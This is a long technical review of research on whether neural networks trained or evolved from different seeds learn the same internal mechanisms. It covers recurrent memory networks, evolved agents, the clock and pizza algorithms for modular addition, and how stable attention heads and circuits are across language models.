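Turner and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree because they used different tasks, and because their own study also tested networks with unexpected inputs. Two of their results partly test this explanation. The different ways of storing a pulse were visible even in ordinary trials, without unexpected inputs. Turner and colleagues also gave unexpected inputs to networks trained on context-dependent integration, one of the tasks on which Maheswaranathan and colleagues had found agreement. The responses varied in degree but not in kind. The task therefore seems to matter more than the test inputs, although the second result comes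 from only one task.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that whether runs agree depends on when the task requires an informative output. Their own tasks require one only at the end of a trial, so the network can do almost anything before then, while Maheswaranathan and colleagues' tasks require one throughout.

When the output is due may affect whether runs agree, but it can't be the whole explanation. In a task called MemoryPro, a network sees an angle, remembers it through a delay of varying length, and reports it only when a cue disappears. Ordinary training still repeatedly finds the same solution, a ring of fixed points with one position for each angle. Jarne and Laje (2019), in *Graceful degradation of recurrent neural networks as a function of network size*, scored their networks' output at every time step on a set of timing, logic and one-bit memory tasks, but still report that networks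 can solve the same task with different dynamics.

### Mechanisms that ordinary training misses

When all runs agree, there may be only one mechanism that works, or training may keep finding the same one of several. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) distinguished between these possibilities for MemoryPro, the flip-flop task and context-dependent integration. They first trained 40 ordinary networks per task, with ten seeds at each of four scales of starting weights. All of these networks learned the standard solution for their task.

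They then trained a new network that had to do the task without resembling an earlier one. Its training minimized

$$L' = L + \lambda S$$

where $L$ is the error on the task, $S$ is the similarity to the earlier network, and $\lambda$ sets how much similarity costs. $S$ measures how well a linear formula can predict the earlier network's activity from the new network's. Before calculating it, they removed the part of the activity that drives the output, since any two successful networks must share that part. A third network then had to differ from both of the first two.

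The direction of the prediction matters because if $S$ had measured how well the earlier network predicts the new one, the new network could have kept a copy of the old mechanism hidden among a lot of unrelated activity.

In all three tasks, the method produced networks that worked without the usual fixed points. The first alternative network for the flip-flop task had no stable fixed point for any of the eight combinations it had to remember, and its activity oscillated instead. The first alternative for MemoryPro stored the angle in a pattern of activity that kept rotating during the delay. These networks also looked different under dynamical similarity analysis, although the training had not penalized similarity on that measure.

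The alternatives performed slightly worse than the standard networks under conditions like those in training. The flip-flop networks' outputs had small but visible imperfections, and the penalized networks usually made larger errors. A strict threshold for success might therefore exclude some of them. But they are good evidence that the standard fixed points aren't the only way to do these tasks. Seeds can agree because the training method tends to produce one solution, even if the task doesn't require it.

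### What small weights and low activity select

In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) worked out this preference in a very simple case. A linear network receives a brief pulse of size $z$ and must output $z$ after a delay $\tau$. It can output anything at all other times. They asked which networks do this with the smallest weights, and which with the least total activity.

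Minimizing the weights and minimizing the activity favor opposite mechanisms. The network with the smallest weights holds the memory in a single pattern of activity, which barely fades if the delay is at least one time unit. In the network with the least activity, the signal is almost absent for most of the delay and then grows rapidly just before the output is due. A long chain of neurons can do this by passing the signal along and amplifying it at each step. Gradient descent from small starting weights finds a solution close to the one with the smallest weights, much as it found (1, 1) in the two-weight example.

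Low activity makes a network sensitive to noise. Let $x(t)$ be the network's activity at time $t$ after a pulse of size 1, and let $q(t)$ describe how much a small disturbance to each neuron at that time would change the final output. The activity at any moment has to lead to an output of 1, so

$$q(t) \cdot x(t) = 1$$

throughout the delay. If the activity is very small, $q(t)$ must be large, and noise then has a large effect on the answer. Adding up the squared sizes of both over time gives

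$$E_x E_q \geq \tau^2$$

where $E_x$ is the total activity and $E_q$ the total sensitivity to noise. With a delay of 10, a network with a total activity of 10 must have a sensitivity of at least 10. If it cuts its activity to 1, its sensitivity must be at least 100.

Qian and Pehlevan found a similar trade-off in nonlinear networks that had to remember either +1 or −1. When large weights were penalized, the networks stored the two answers in separate stable fixed points. When the penalty on activity relative to that on weights passed a critical value, the fixed points disappeared and the networks relied on a brief, well-timed burst of activity instead. Changing the penalties thus changed which attractors the networks had, even though the task stayed the same.

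Evolved agents often face no penalty for large weights. Izquierdo's counting agents, for example, could have large weights without losing any fitness. The lack of a penalty, together with large random starting weights, might be one reason evolutionary runs differ. Adding a small penalty for large weights to the fitness function would be an easy way to test this.

### Twenty networks that switch rhythms

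A score that leaves part of the output unconstrained can also allow different mechanisms. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks with adaptive time constants*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) trained 20 networks of 100 neurons to switch between four rhythms (theta, alpha, beta and gamma, from slowest to fastest). The output was the average activity of all the neurons. The score depended only on how much of the output's power was in the right frequency band, so the networks had to produce a rhythm for several seconds, but its exact frequency, size and timing could vary.

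The networks evolved two ways to switch from alpha (8–13 hertz) to beta (14–29 hertz). In seven of them, the individual neurons largely stopped oscillating at the alpha frequency. In the other thirteen, the neurons kept oscillating at that frequency but at different points in the cycle, so they canceled out in the average. In one of these networks, the neurons' alpha oscillations roughly doubled on average while alpha vanished from the output. Both methods score the same because the score depends only on the average.

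Other features hardly varied. In the networks as a group, a small number of fast neurons dominated the beta and gamma rhythms. When Yamaguti and Nakamura stopped the fastest 10 percent of neurons from oscillating, the typical network lost essentially all of its beta and gamma power. Stopping the slowest 10 percent left 79 percent of the beta power and 96 percent of the gamma power.

The physics of the model neurons can explain much of this agreement. A neuron with a time constant of 50 milliseconds smooths out fast changes, so its state follows a 40-hertz input at only about 8 percent of full strength. With a time constant of 5 milliseconds, it follows at about 62 percent. A network that produces a fast rhythm is therefore likely to use its fast neurons, whatever its seed. No comparable constraint forces the network to remove alpha in one particular way.

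This result also counts against the idea that runs agree whenever a task requires output throughout a trial. These networks had to produce output for most of each trial, but many different outputs would have earned the same score.

### Does evolution produce more variety than gradient descent?

Separate runs may diverge because mutations can move a network from one solution to another that gradient descent would be unlikely to reach from there, and because evolution doesn't inherently favor small weights. But a population also tries many starting points at once and keeps the best, so the runs may all end up with the mechanism that is easiest to find.

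*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods. It uses networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture comes from a small network that takes a pixel's position and outputs its color. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm then made the next set by changing the parent networks' weights and adding neurons and connections.

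One of the evolved networks draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network by gradient descent to draw the same skull, and its picture was effectively identical. Each network's only input is a position, so the activity of each neuron can also be drawn as a picture, which makes it easy to see how the two networks build the image.

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and continues to the output. Changing one weight can widen the mouth or make one eye wink. In the trained network, the images produced by individual neurons are irregular patchworks with little symmetry before the final layer, and changing a weight distorts the skull in ways that make no visual sense. Kumar and colleagues call this a "fractured entangled representation". The network splits what should be one regularity into several pieces, and these pieces also affect unrelated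 parts of the image.

The comparison controlled for some possible explanations of the difference. The trained network had the same layered structure as a converted version of the evolved one, and it remained disorganized when its activity was viewed in other ways. The same general contrast appeared in two other Picbreeder images.

But the two networks differ in more than the search method. People guided the evolution, and they may have preferred networks whose offspring changed in sensible ways. They also had no fixed target and could follow whatever looked interesting, while gradient descent was used to reproduce a finished skull from the start. The evolved network grew gradually from a simpler one, while the trained network had its full size throughout. Any of these differences could explain why the evolved network is better organized. Kumar and colleagues expect evolution toward a single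 fixed goal to produce fractured networks too. Most minimally cognitive agents evolve toward a fixed fitness score with no human guidance, so the well-organized skull network is a poor guide to their internal organization.

The comparison also doesn't show how much the results of either process vary from run to run, only that the two processes can produce different mechanisms for the same output. The ensembles described so far can't settle this either, because Merritt and colleagues' 26 evolved networks and Turner and colleagues' 400 trained ones differed in task and size, and the two teams sorted their networks in different ways.

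A fair test would run evolution and gradient descent many times on one task, with the same small network and the same range of starting weights. It would keep only networks that reach the same score and use the same method to sort them by mechanism. Some of the evolutionary runs should penalize large weights. Without those runs, any extra variety among the evolved networks might come from the lack of a preference for small weights, and gradient descent from large starting weights might produce just as much.

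## Do agents that match in training still match under new conditions?

Two networks can agree on every input in their training and still disagree on others. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) set up such a case in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* by training 270 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to judge strings of parentheses. A model could use a counting rule, which accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, or a nesting rule, which also requires each closing parenthesis to match an earlier opening one. Every training string either passed both rules, like `(())`, or failed both, like `(()`. The string `())(` passes the counting rule but fails the nesting rule.

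All 270 models classified at least 99 percent of ordinary strings correctly. On strings where the two rules disagree, most models fell into two groups, one for each rule. Which rule a model followed depended on its number of layers, the penalty on large weights and the seed. A small third group judged the new strings only by their first symbol. That shortcut would misclassify about a quarter of ordinary strings, so these models can't have relied on it in training.

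Evolved agents can also match in training and then come apart, as they did when Merritt and colleagues gave them unfamiliar partners.

### Counting landmarks in new places

Izquierdo tested this with the agents that had to return to the landmark where they had found food. In the first half of a trial, an agent explored a line with three landmarks. Izquierdo then removed the food and put the agent back at the start. The distance to the landmarks and the spacing between them varied across trials, so an agent could not find the right landmark by distance alone.

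One hundred runs at each network size produced 3 successful agents with three neurons, 9 with four and 10 with five. All 22 had a fitness above 0.99 out of a possible 1. Most moved forward to the right landmark and stopped. A few moved back and forth around it, and a few overshot and came back.

During evolution, the starting distance and the spacing both stayed between 13 and 17 units. Izquierdo then tested each agent on every combination of the two from 0 to 40 units in steps of 0.1, with the food at each of the three landmarks and three different delays before the second half, about 1.4 million trials per agent. An agent passed a layout if it stayed within 5 units of the correct landmark in all nine combinations of food location and delay.

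Every agent could handle far more layouts than it had evolved with, from 5.9 times the trained range for the weakest agent to 36.9 times for the strongest. The test layouts covered 100 times the trained range, so the weakest agent passed about 6 percent of them and the strongest about 37 percent. Some three-neuron agents did better than some with five, so the number of neurons did not determine the result.

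Some of these passes may not have required counting. If the landmarks are no more than 5 units apart, an agent that always stops at the middle one is close enough to all three to pass.

Izquierdo concluded only that the agents may use different strategies and neural implementations, and left the analysis of their networks to future work. Differences in the range of layouts the agents can handle aren't enough to establish that their mechanisms differ, because agents with the same mechanism could also differ in range. For example, a slower agent might not reach a distant landmark in time.

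Varying the width of the landmarks could reveal more about the mechanism. Izquierdo suggests this test but did not run it. All the landmarks were two units wide, so an agent could succeed either by counting each landmark as one or by adding up its sensor signal as it passed them. At a steady speed, both methods give the same answer. But if one landmark were twice as wide, an agent that adds up the signal would treat it as roughly two landmarks and stop too early.

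### Stretching the trained range

Turner and colleagues looked at both the internal activity of their networks and their responses to new inputs. The three tasks were comparing two pulses (delayed discrimination), repeating an interval (interval reproduction), and reporting which of two intervals was longer (interval discrimination). After training the networks, they tested them with stronger pulses or longer intervals than any used in training.

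In interval reproduction, the trained intervals were 20 to 50 steps long. The state of one network followed a nearly circular path during the first interval, and longer intervals showed that this path led to a limit cycle. A network on such a cycle can't reliably time long intervals because its state repeats. If the cycle takes 60 steps, for instance, the network is in the same state after 70 steps as after 130.

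Another network used one path of states for both intervals, and that path ended in a response. In training, the second pulse always arrived in time to move the state to the right point on the path. When the pulse came much later, the state reached the end of the path first, and the network responded before the interval was over. Both networks had done well on the trained intervals but failed in different ways on longer ones.

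Delayed discrimination gave a similar result. The networks that used a limit cycle as their memory answered correctly in training, even though the delay varied and the second pulse could arrive at any point in the cycle. But the output of one such network began to oscillate with stronger pulses and longer delays. In interval discrimination, the link between a network's internal path and its errors on new inputs was less clear.

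### Sorting networks by their long-run behavior

Turner and colleagues then reduced each network to a small graph. Their program runs a network for a long time, adds the task's pulses at suitable points, and follows the state each time until it slows down or begins to repeat. It merges paths that converge and removes details that don't affect how the network responds. Each node in the graph represents a group of states with the same output and the same possible responses to input. Each arrow represents either a pulse or what the network does without one, so a limit cycle can appear as a node with an arrow back to itself.

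The graphs leave out a lot. Turner and colleagues note that they discard the time between states, so a graph for interval reproduction doesn't explain why the response comes at the right moment. The number of types also depends on a setting for how close two paths must come before the program merges them. With the setting they chose, a few types covered most of the networks:

| Task | Common types | Share of the 400 networks | Kappa |
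|---|---|---|---|
| Interval reproduction | 4 | 93% | 0.37 |
| Delayed discrimination | 8 | 69% | 0.46 |
| Interval discrimination | 4 | 88% | 0.45 |

The last column shows how well activity during trained trials predicted a network's type. Turner and colleagues measured features of each network's path, such as its speed and curvature, and fitted a classifier to 90 percent of the networks. They tested it on the other 10 percent and repeated this 50 times with different random splits. Cohen's kappa corrects the classifier's accuracy for chance:

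$$\kappa = \frac{p - p_c}{1 - p_c}$$

Here $p$ is the share of correct predictions and $p_c$ is the share expected from guessing. Guessing gives a kappa of 0 and perfect prediction gives 1. If guessing were right 40 percent of the time, for example, a kappa of 0.37 would mean the classifier was right about 62 percent of the time.

A network's activity on familiar inputs contains some information about what it will do on unfamiliar ones, but far from all of it. In interval reproduction, the classifier confused the two most common types with each other. Networks of these types have similar dynamics during the trained intervals and differ only after responding, so a better classifier might not help much. In interval discrimination, the classifier could tell types with a limit cycle from types without one. Prediction also worked better for gated recurrent units trained on interval reproduction,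 with a kappa of 0.61.

Low error in training doesn't guarantee that networks will match under new conditions. When Turner and colleagues tested context-dependent integration with unfamiliar inputs, even networks with very low training error made errors of quite different sizes. Further training reduced this variation but didn't remove it.

### Predicting which rule a model will follow

Li and colleagues predicted their transformers' behavior from the attention heads, the components that determine which parts of a string a model uses. In some models, a head's attention on ordinary strings depended on whether more parentheses had closed than opened by each position. Applying the nesting rule requires this information, and models with such a head usually followed the rule on the new strings.

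Li and colleagues tested whether the two types of nesting-related head they had found carry out the nesting rule, by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier positions. This made models with one type worse at applying the rule to new strings, as expected, but made models with the other type better at it. The second type interfered with the rule, even though its presence was a good sign that a model would follow it.

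The same change lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 percent on average, and its effects on ordinary and new strings were weakly correlated (0.24). A component whose removal barely affects accuracy on familiar inputs can therefore matter a great deal on unfamiliar ones.

### Changing the task

Conditions can also change so much that the old behavior becomes wrong. In *Adaptability and Neural Reuse in Minimally Cognitive Agents*, Setzler and Izquierdo (2017) evolved agents on two versions of a task based on Beer's circle-and-diamond experiment. Agents had to catch circles and avoid horizontal lines in version A, and do the reverse in version B. Whenever the best agent in a population reached a fitness of 95 percent, the task switched to the other version.

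Of 40 runs, 17 did not reach the threshold within 2,500 generations. In 9 of the other 23, the population got faster at adapting to each switch. In the run that Setzler and Izquierdo describe in detail, the population needed about 500 generations to master each version for the first time. After that, it needed between 1 and 30 generations per switch. There were 98 switches in all.

Setzler and Izquierdo compared the best agent from the first time the population mastered version A with the best from the second time. The two were equally good at version A. The first was specialized, and no agent with similar parameters was good at version B. The second had a nearly identical network to an agent that was good at version B. Both this second agent and its near match moved back and forth under the falling object several times before settling under it or leaving, so they differed mainly in which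 shape they left. Setzler and Izquierdo call this neural reuse, because evolution kept most of a network built for one task and used it for another.

Setzler and Izquierdo made many copies of each of the two version-A agents, with small random changes. Most copies of the specialized agent still performed well at version A, but performance varied much more among copies of the adaptable one. In this run, the network that evolution could adapt more easily was also easier to disrupt with random changes.

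The population as a whole adapted, not any single agent. The scores for the two versions always add up to 100 percent, so an agent that scores 95 percent on version A scores 5 percent on version B. But after the early switches, the best score in the population didn't fall nearly that low, so some agents must already have been doing better at the new version.

The evidence for two kinds of network is strongest in this one run. For the other eight, Setzler and Izquierdo showed that the best agents from successive switches had much more similar parameters than agents from unrelated runs. But each population started from the one before the switch, so some similarity is expected. The specialized and adaptable agents also came from the same run at different times, so their difference reflects that population's history rather than a different seed.

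### Different mechanisms that respond alike

Two networks that respond differently to a new input must differ in some way that affects their response to it, but networks that respond alike may still have different mechanisms. Setzler and Izquierdo show agents from two runs that use the same outward strategy in both versions of the task, although their networks look quite different. However, Setzler and Izquierdo compared only the networks' connections and biases.

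An analysis of attractors provides better evidence. Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021), in *Slow manifolds within network dynamics encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, trained 1,524 networks to remember two stimuli in turn and report their sum. They varied the networks' initial settings as well as their random weights, and sorted the results by where a network's state would go if the delay continued indefinitely:

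- In 703 networks, the state stayed at a fixed point that stored the memory.
- In 534, the state moved slowly toward a fixed point that did not store the memory, and the network held the memory along the way.
- In 182, the state approached a limit cycle.
- In 105, it approached either a fixed point or a limit cycle, depending on the stimulus.

Networks in the first group, which stored memories at fixed points, still worked when the delay was five times as long as in training. Networks in the second group worked with delays up to twice as long, but gradually lost the memory beyond that. But noise in the first stimulus easily pushed networks in the first group toward the wrong fixed point, while those in the second group still worked even when the noise was strong.

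On both tests, the networks with limit cycles behaved much like the second group, losing the memory during long delays but resisting noise. Ghazizadeh and Ching explain that the cycle shapes the surrounding dynamics so that the state approaches it slowly, and the memory lasts during this approach rather than being stored in the cycle itself. Whether the two groups share a mechanism therefore depends on whether we compare their attractors, which differ, or their dynamics during the task, which are similar.

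The choice of test also matters. In Ghazizadeh and Ching's study, noise did the most damage to networks that held memories at fixed points. Qian and Pehlevan found nearly the reverse in their linear networks, where steady activity protected a memory from noise much better than a late burst did. But they added noise to the neurons throughout the trial, not to the stimulus, and their linear networks had no competing fixed points to fall into. Networks that Qian and Pehlevan trained to be dissimilar sometimes outperformed standard networks on difficult or unfamiliar inputs.

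Even two tests of the same kind can rank networks differently. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares image classifiers trained with different random seeds. Each is scored by how often one can prove that a slight change to an image won't change its answer. Seeds that did well on one set of handwritten digits also did well on another, but for classifiers that detect frost on Mars, the correlation between scores on the two sets was as low as 31 percent. A seed that looked unusually good on the first set could therefore be ordinary on the second.

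In some cases no input can distinguish two mechanisms. Two of the memory networks that Bohm and colleagues evolved report the same earlier bits for any stream of input, although one keeps the bits separate and the other mixes them. Albertini and Sontag's theorem rules out such pairs among the continuous networks it covers, but no experiment can try every possible input to a continuous network. To tell the two memory networks apart, a researcher could flip a single neuron partway through a trial, which would corrupt one stored bit in the first network but could corrupt two in the second.

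## Do transformers trained from different seeds share the same circuits?

Researchers who study language models also change a network's internal activity partway through a computation to test whether models trained from different seeds work alike. The transformers used in language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a long list of numbers for each one. Researchers call these lists the residual stream, and each layer adds to them. The layer's attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, with different heads drawing on tokens in different ways, and a small feed-forward network then processes each token separately.

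### Strong and weak universality

The universality hypothesis is that similar networks trained on similar data form similar features and circuits. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two forms. Strong universality means that the same features and circuits appear in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality means that the models share underlying principles, but each implements them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

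To test this, Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks to combine the elements of a mathematical group. One such group is the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Given two rearrangements, the network had to find the single one that has the same effect as doing both in order. The networks turned each rearrangement into a matrix, multiplied the two matrices, and read the answer off the product.

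Mathematicians call a translation into matrices a representation, and a group has several. One representation assigns each rearrangement a single number, its sign, which is +1 if the rearrangement takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. Multiplying the signs of two rearrangements gives the sign of their combination, but that only narrows the answer to 60 of the 120 possibilities, so a network also needs a richer representation. Of the six representations available, the network that Chughtai and colleagues analyzed most closely used the sign and one made of 4-by-4 matrices.

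The networks consistently used this general algorithm, but the seed affected which representations they learned, how many, and in what order. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the evidence supports weak universality and counts against strong universality. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), reaches a similar conclusion. Attention patterns, features and circuits recur across models, which supports the weak form, but the evidence for the strong form comes mostly from similarity scores, which recent studies have found fragile.

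### Clocks and pizzas

The most disputed case is modular addition, which works like addition on a clock face. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Neel Nanda and coworkers found that a transformer does this by adding angles, a method that became known as the clock algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) later reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some transformers use a different method, which they called the pizza algorithm.

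Both algorithms start by placing the numbers evenly around a circle. The transformers worked modulo 59, but an example modulo 12 is easier to follow. In that example, 10 is at an angle of 300 degrees, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90 degrees, with coordinates (0, 1).

The clock algorithm adds the two angles. It has to do so from the coordinates, using the formulas

$$x = x_a x_b - y_a y_b \qquad \text{and} \qquad y = x_a y_b + y_a x_b$$

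For 10 and 3, the formulas give (0.87, 0.5), which is at 30 degrees, the position of 1. They multiply one input by the other, which a transformer can do with its attention.

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers instead. For 10 and 3 this is (0.25, 0.07), which lies inside the circle in the direction of 15 degrees. The midpoint of 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, lies in the opposite direction, at 195 degrees. Every pair that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on this same line through the center, and every other answer has its own line, so the network only has to find which thin slice of the pizza contains the midpoint. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the answer, since both 15 and 195 degrees become 30. Finding a midpoint requires no multiplication, and ReLU neurons can approximately double the angle by combining absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close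 to $\cos 2t$.

The weakness of the pizza algorithm is that opposite numbers have their midpoint at the center. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 have different sums but the same midpoint, so the network can't tell them apart. More generally, the pizza algorithm's score for the correct answer is proportional to the midpoint's distance from the center:

| Sum modulo 12 | Clock score for the correct answer | Pizza score for the correct answer |
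|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 11 + 2 = 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

A network can get around this by using several circles that order the numbers differently. Modulo 59, two numbers 29 apart are almost opposite each other on a circle that lists the numbers in order. On a circle where consecutive numbers are two places apart, the same two numbers are neighbors.

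Zhong and colleagues used these scores to identify the algorithm. They compared a transformer with ordinary attention to one whose attention was fixed to weight both inputs equally. When they reduced the fixed-attention network to a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation in its outputs and the clock formula about 75 percent. Its accuracy fell to 33 percent overall and to zero for inputs certain distances apart. The ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on the distance between the inputs.

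Zhong and colleagues then trained transformers with attention partway between fixed and ordinary. Those closer to fixed attention mostly used the pizza algorithm, and those closer to ordinary attention mostly used the clock algorithm. So this difference comes largely from the architecture and is not good evidence that seeds alone produce different algorithms. Only 34 percent of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. Some of the others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work to analyze.

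### A common shape

In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argued that the clock and pizza networks actually use the same algorithm. They looked at all the neurons that work with one circle as a group. Before its ReLU is applied, the activity of a typical first-layer neuron is approximately

$$\cos(\theta_a + \phi_L) + \cos(\theta_b + \phi_R)$$

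where $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the angles of the two inputs, and $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are shifts that the neuron has learned. If the two shifts are equal, with a common value $\phi$, this becomes

$$(\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b)\cos\phi - (\sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b)\sin\phi$$

The neurons' activity now depends only on the sums of the two inputs' coordinates, which are twice the coordinates of the midpoint. Their joint activity therefore forms a flat disc, however many neurons there are, as in the pizza algorithm. If the shifts are unrelated, the group keeps the two angles separate, and its activity forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the coordinates of the two inputs flattens the torus into the disc.

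Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded Zhong and colleagues' published clock and pizza networks and found a disc in both. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in each group of neurons they examined. They also trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. In both kinds of transformer, the two inputs in that pair were close to equal, as they would be if the neuron's shifts were equal. On a standard measure of the distance between distributions, the two kinds were 0.02 to 0.03 apart, while each was about 0.2 away from a simpler network that received its inputs side by side and formed a torus.

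They conclude that the clock algorithm, as originally described, does not occur naturally. The evidence for a shared disc is strong, but this conclusion seems to go too far. A few neurons in the transformers with ordinary attention responded to the sum of the angles, as the clock algorithm requires. The two kinds of transformer also differed considerably on one of Zhong and colleagues' measures, which compares how a network responds to small changes in each input. If the clock network relied only on the midpoint, it would be hard to explain why its accuracy with one circle did not depend on the distance between the inputs.

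Whether these networks match therefore depends on how one describes them:

| Description | Do the networks match? |
|---|---|
| They turn two positions on a circle into the position of their sum | Yes, in all four designs |
| Shape of the first layer's activity | A disc in both kinds of transformer, a torus in the network with side-by-side inputs |
| Response to small changes in each input | The two kinds of transformer differ on average |
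| Which circles they use | Probably differs between seeds, since circles are the representations of this group |

A similar problem arises in language models. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine small language models (Pythia-70m) that differ only in seed. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into a few features from a large dictionary, on one model's residual stream. When applied to a model from another seed, the autoencoder did worse than guessing the average activity every time. After McCann applied the single rotation that best aligned the two models' activity, the same autoencoder explained between 85 and 99 percent of the variance, almost as much as in the model it came from, so the models' features look nearly the same once they are rotated into the same coordinates.

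McCann also reports that the dictionaries of different seeds contain closely matching directions, apparently before any rotation. This is puzzling because the fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, which should have destroyed such a match.

### Comparing attention heads

Attention patterns avoid the problem of rotated coordinates because every model's heads attend over the same input tokens. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) used them to compare language models across seeds in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained 26 designs from scratch, with 50 seeds for each two-, four- or eight-layer design and five for each 12-layer design the size of GPT-2 small.

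For each prompt, a head produces a table of how much each token attends to itself and to every earlier token. Bali and colleagues compared two heads by taking the cosine similarity of their tables, averaged over 100 prompts. To calculate a head's stability, they found the most similar head in the same layer of each model trained from another seed, then averaged those similarity scores. Any head in the layer can be the match, so the order of the heads doesn't affect the result.

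In an eight-layer model, the average stability of attention heads fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again toward the last. Stability dipped more in the middle layers of deeper models, and longer prompts lowered it. Adding weight decay, which keeps weights small, made heads clearly more stable in the deeper models and barely changed how well the models predicted text. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that penalties on complex connections made recurrent networks more alike.

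A stability of 0.70 does not mean that 70 percent of heads have a match, because heads that attend differently can still score well above zero. If one head gives 80 percent of a token's attention to the previous token and 20 percent to the first token in the text, and another head does the reverse, their cosine similarity is 0.47. Some of the dip in the middle layers may come from how the score works. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the early and late layers resemble other heads in their own layer, while those in the middle are more distinctive. A head that resembles the rest of its layer is easy to match in another model, even if no head there does the same job.

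Bali and colleagues removed attention heads one at a time and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In deeper layers, the heads that were less stable across seeds tended to be more important, although the correlations were small and noisy. The residual stream seemed much more stable than the heads that write to it, but its stability was measured with a different similarity score, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

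### Five ways for circuits to correspond

A best-match score assumes that similar attention patterns make two heads "the same". Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five separate kinds of correspondence:

| Correspondence | What two models would share |
|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job, wherever they are |
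| Developmental | Components that appear at a similar point in training |
| Positional | Components in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
| Relational | Components that interact with other parts in the same way |
| Configurational | Components that occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activity |

Trott tested the developmental and positional kinds on heads that attend to the previous token, using Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds per size. At 16 points in training, Trott ran the models on sentences from ten English stories and measured how much each head attended to the previous token.

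In all four sizes, a strong previous-token head appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A curve based on training step alone, ignoring size and seed, explained 95 percent of the variation in the strongest head's score. The heads' positions were much less consistent across seeds, and especially across sizes. Two models can therefore develop the same kind of head at the same point in training but in different layers.

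In larger models, previous-token attention appeared somewhat earlier, grew faster and reached a higher peak. But Trott tracked the strongest head in each model, and larger models have more heads, which could by itself raise the maximum. Trott also points out that an attention pattern alone doesn't establish what a head does. Previous-token heads are also a favorable case for finding shared circuits, because they are useful in almost any language model.

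### Counting the heads that carry an answer

To establish what attention heads do, researchers have to intervene on them. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (November 2026), He, Wu and colleagues measured the size of circuits using a method called an interchange intervention. For example, a model might read "After Ann and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to" and predict "Ann". In a second prompt, called the donor, Ann gives the bill, so the answer should be "Tom". The experimenter runs the first prompt again, but replaces the outputs of a few chosen heads at the last token with their outputs from the donor run. If the model now prefers "Tom", those heads carried the information that decides the answer.

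The success rate of a set of heads is the share of prompt pairs for which this works. The circuit size is the number of heads in the smallest set whose success rate is above a chosen threshold.

He and colleagues applied the same test to 30 recurrent networks with six hidden units, which they had trained to report whether the number of 1s so far in a string of bits was odd or even. All 30 did this perfectly. At a threshold of 0.9, the smallest sufficient set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Half of the donor strings had the same correct answer as the original, so replacing no units would succeed about half the time. This makes a threshold of 0.9 less strict here than in the language models, where the two answers always differ.

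The language models were GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, and five models of the same architecture that differ from each other only in seed. All six chose the right name at least 98.9 percent of the time. For each model, He and colleagues tested every possible combination of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 prompt pairs:

| Model | Success rate of best pair | Success rate of best three | Heads needed at 0.9 | Heads needed at 0.95 |
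|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.466 | 0.905 | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 0.963 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 0.907 | 0.992 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 |

GPT-2 small needs more than two heads, because its best pair works less than half the time. But OpenAI trained it separately from the five seed models, on different data, and it scales attention slightly differently. Its larger circuit may therefore be unrelated to the seed.

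The five seed models allow a fairer comparison, and whether they agree depends on the threshold. All five need two heads at 0.9, but two of them need three at 0.95. Even the agreement at 0.9 is uncertain, because a success rate of 0.905 measured on 2,048 prompt pairs has a standard error of about 0.006. Another sample of prompts could easily put seeds 49 and 343 below the threshold.

A difference of one head may not mean much either. He and colleagues followed one of the seed models through the second half of its training. At the 0.95 threshold, its circuit went from two heads to three and back to two, while its accuracy hardly changed. The model differed from its own earlier versions as much as the five final models differ from each other.

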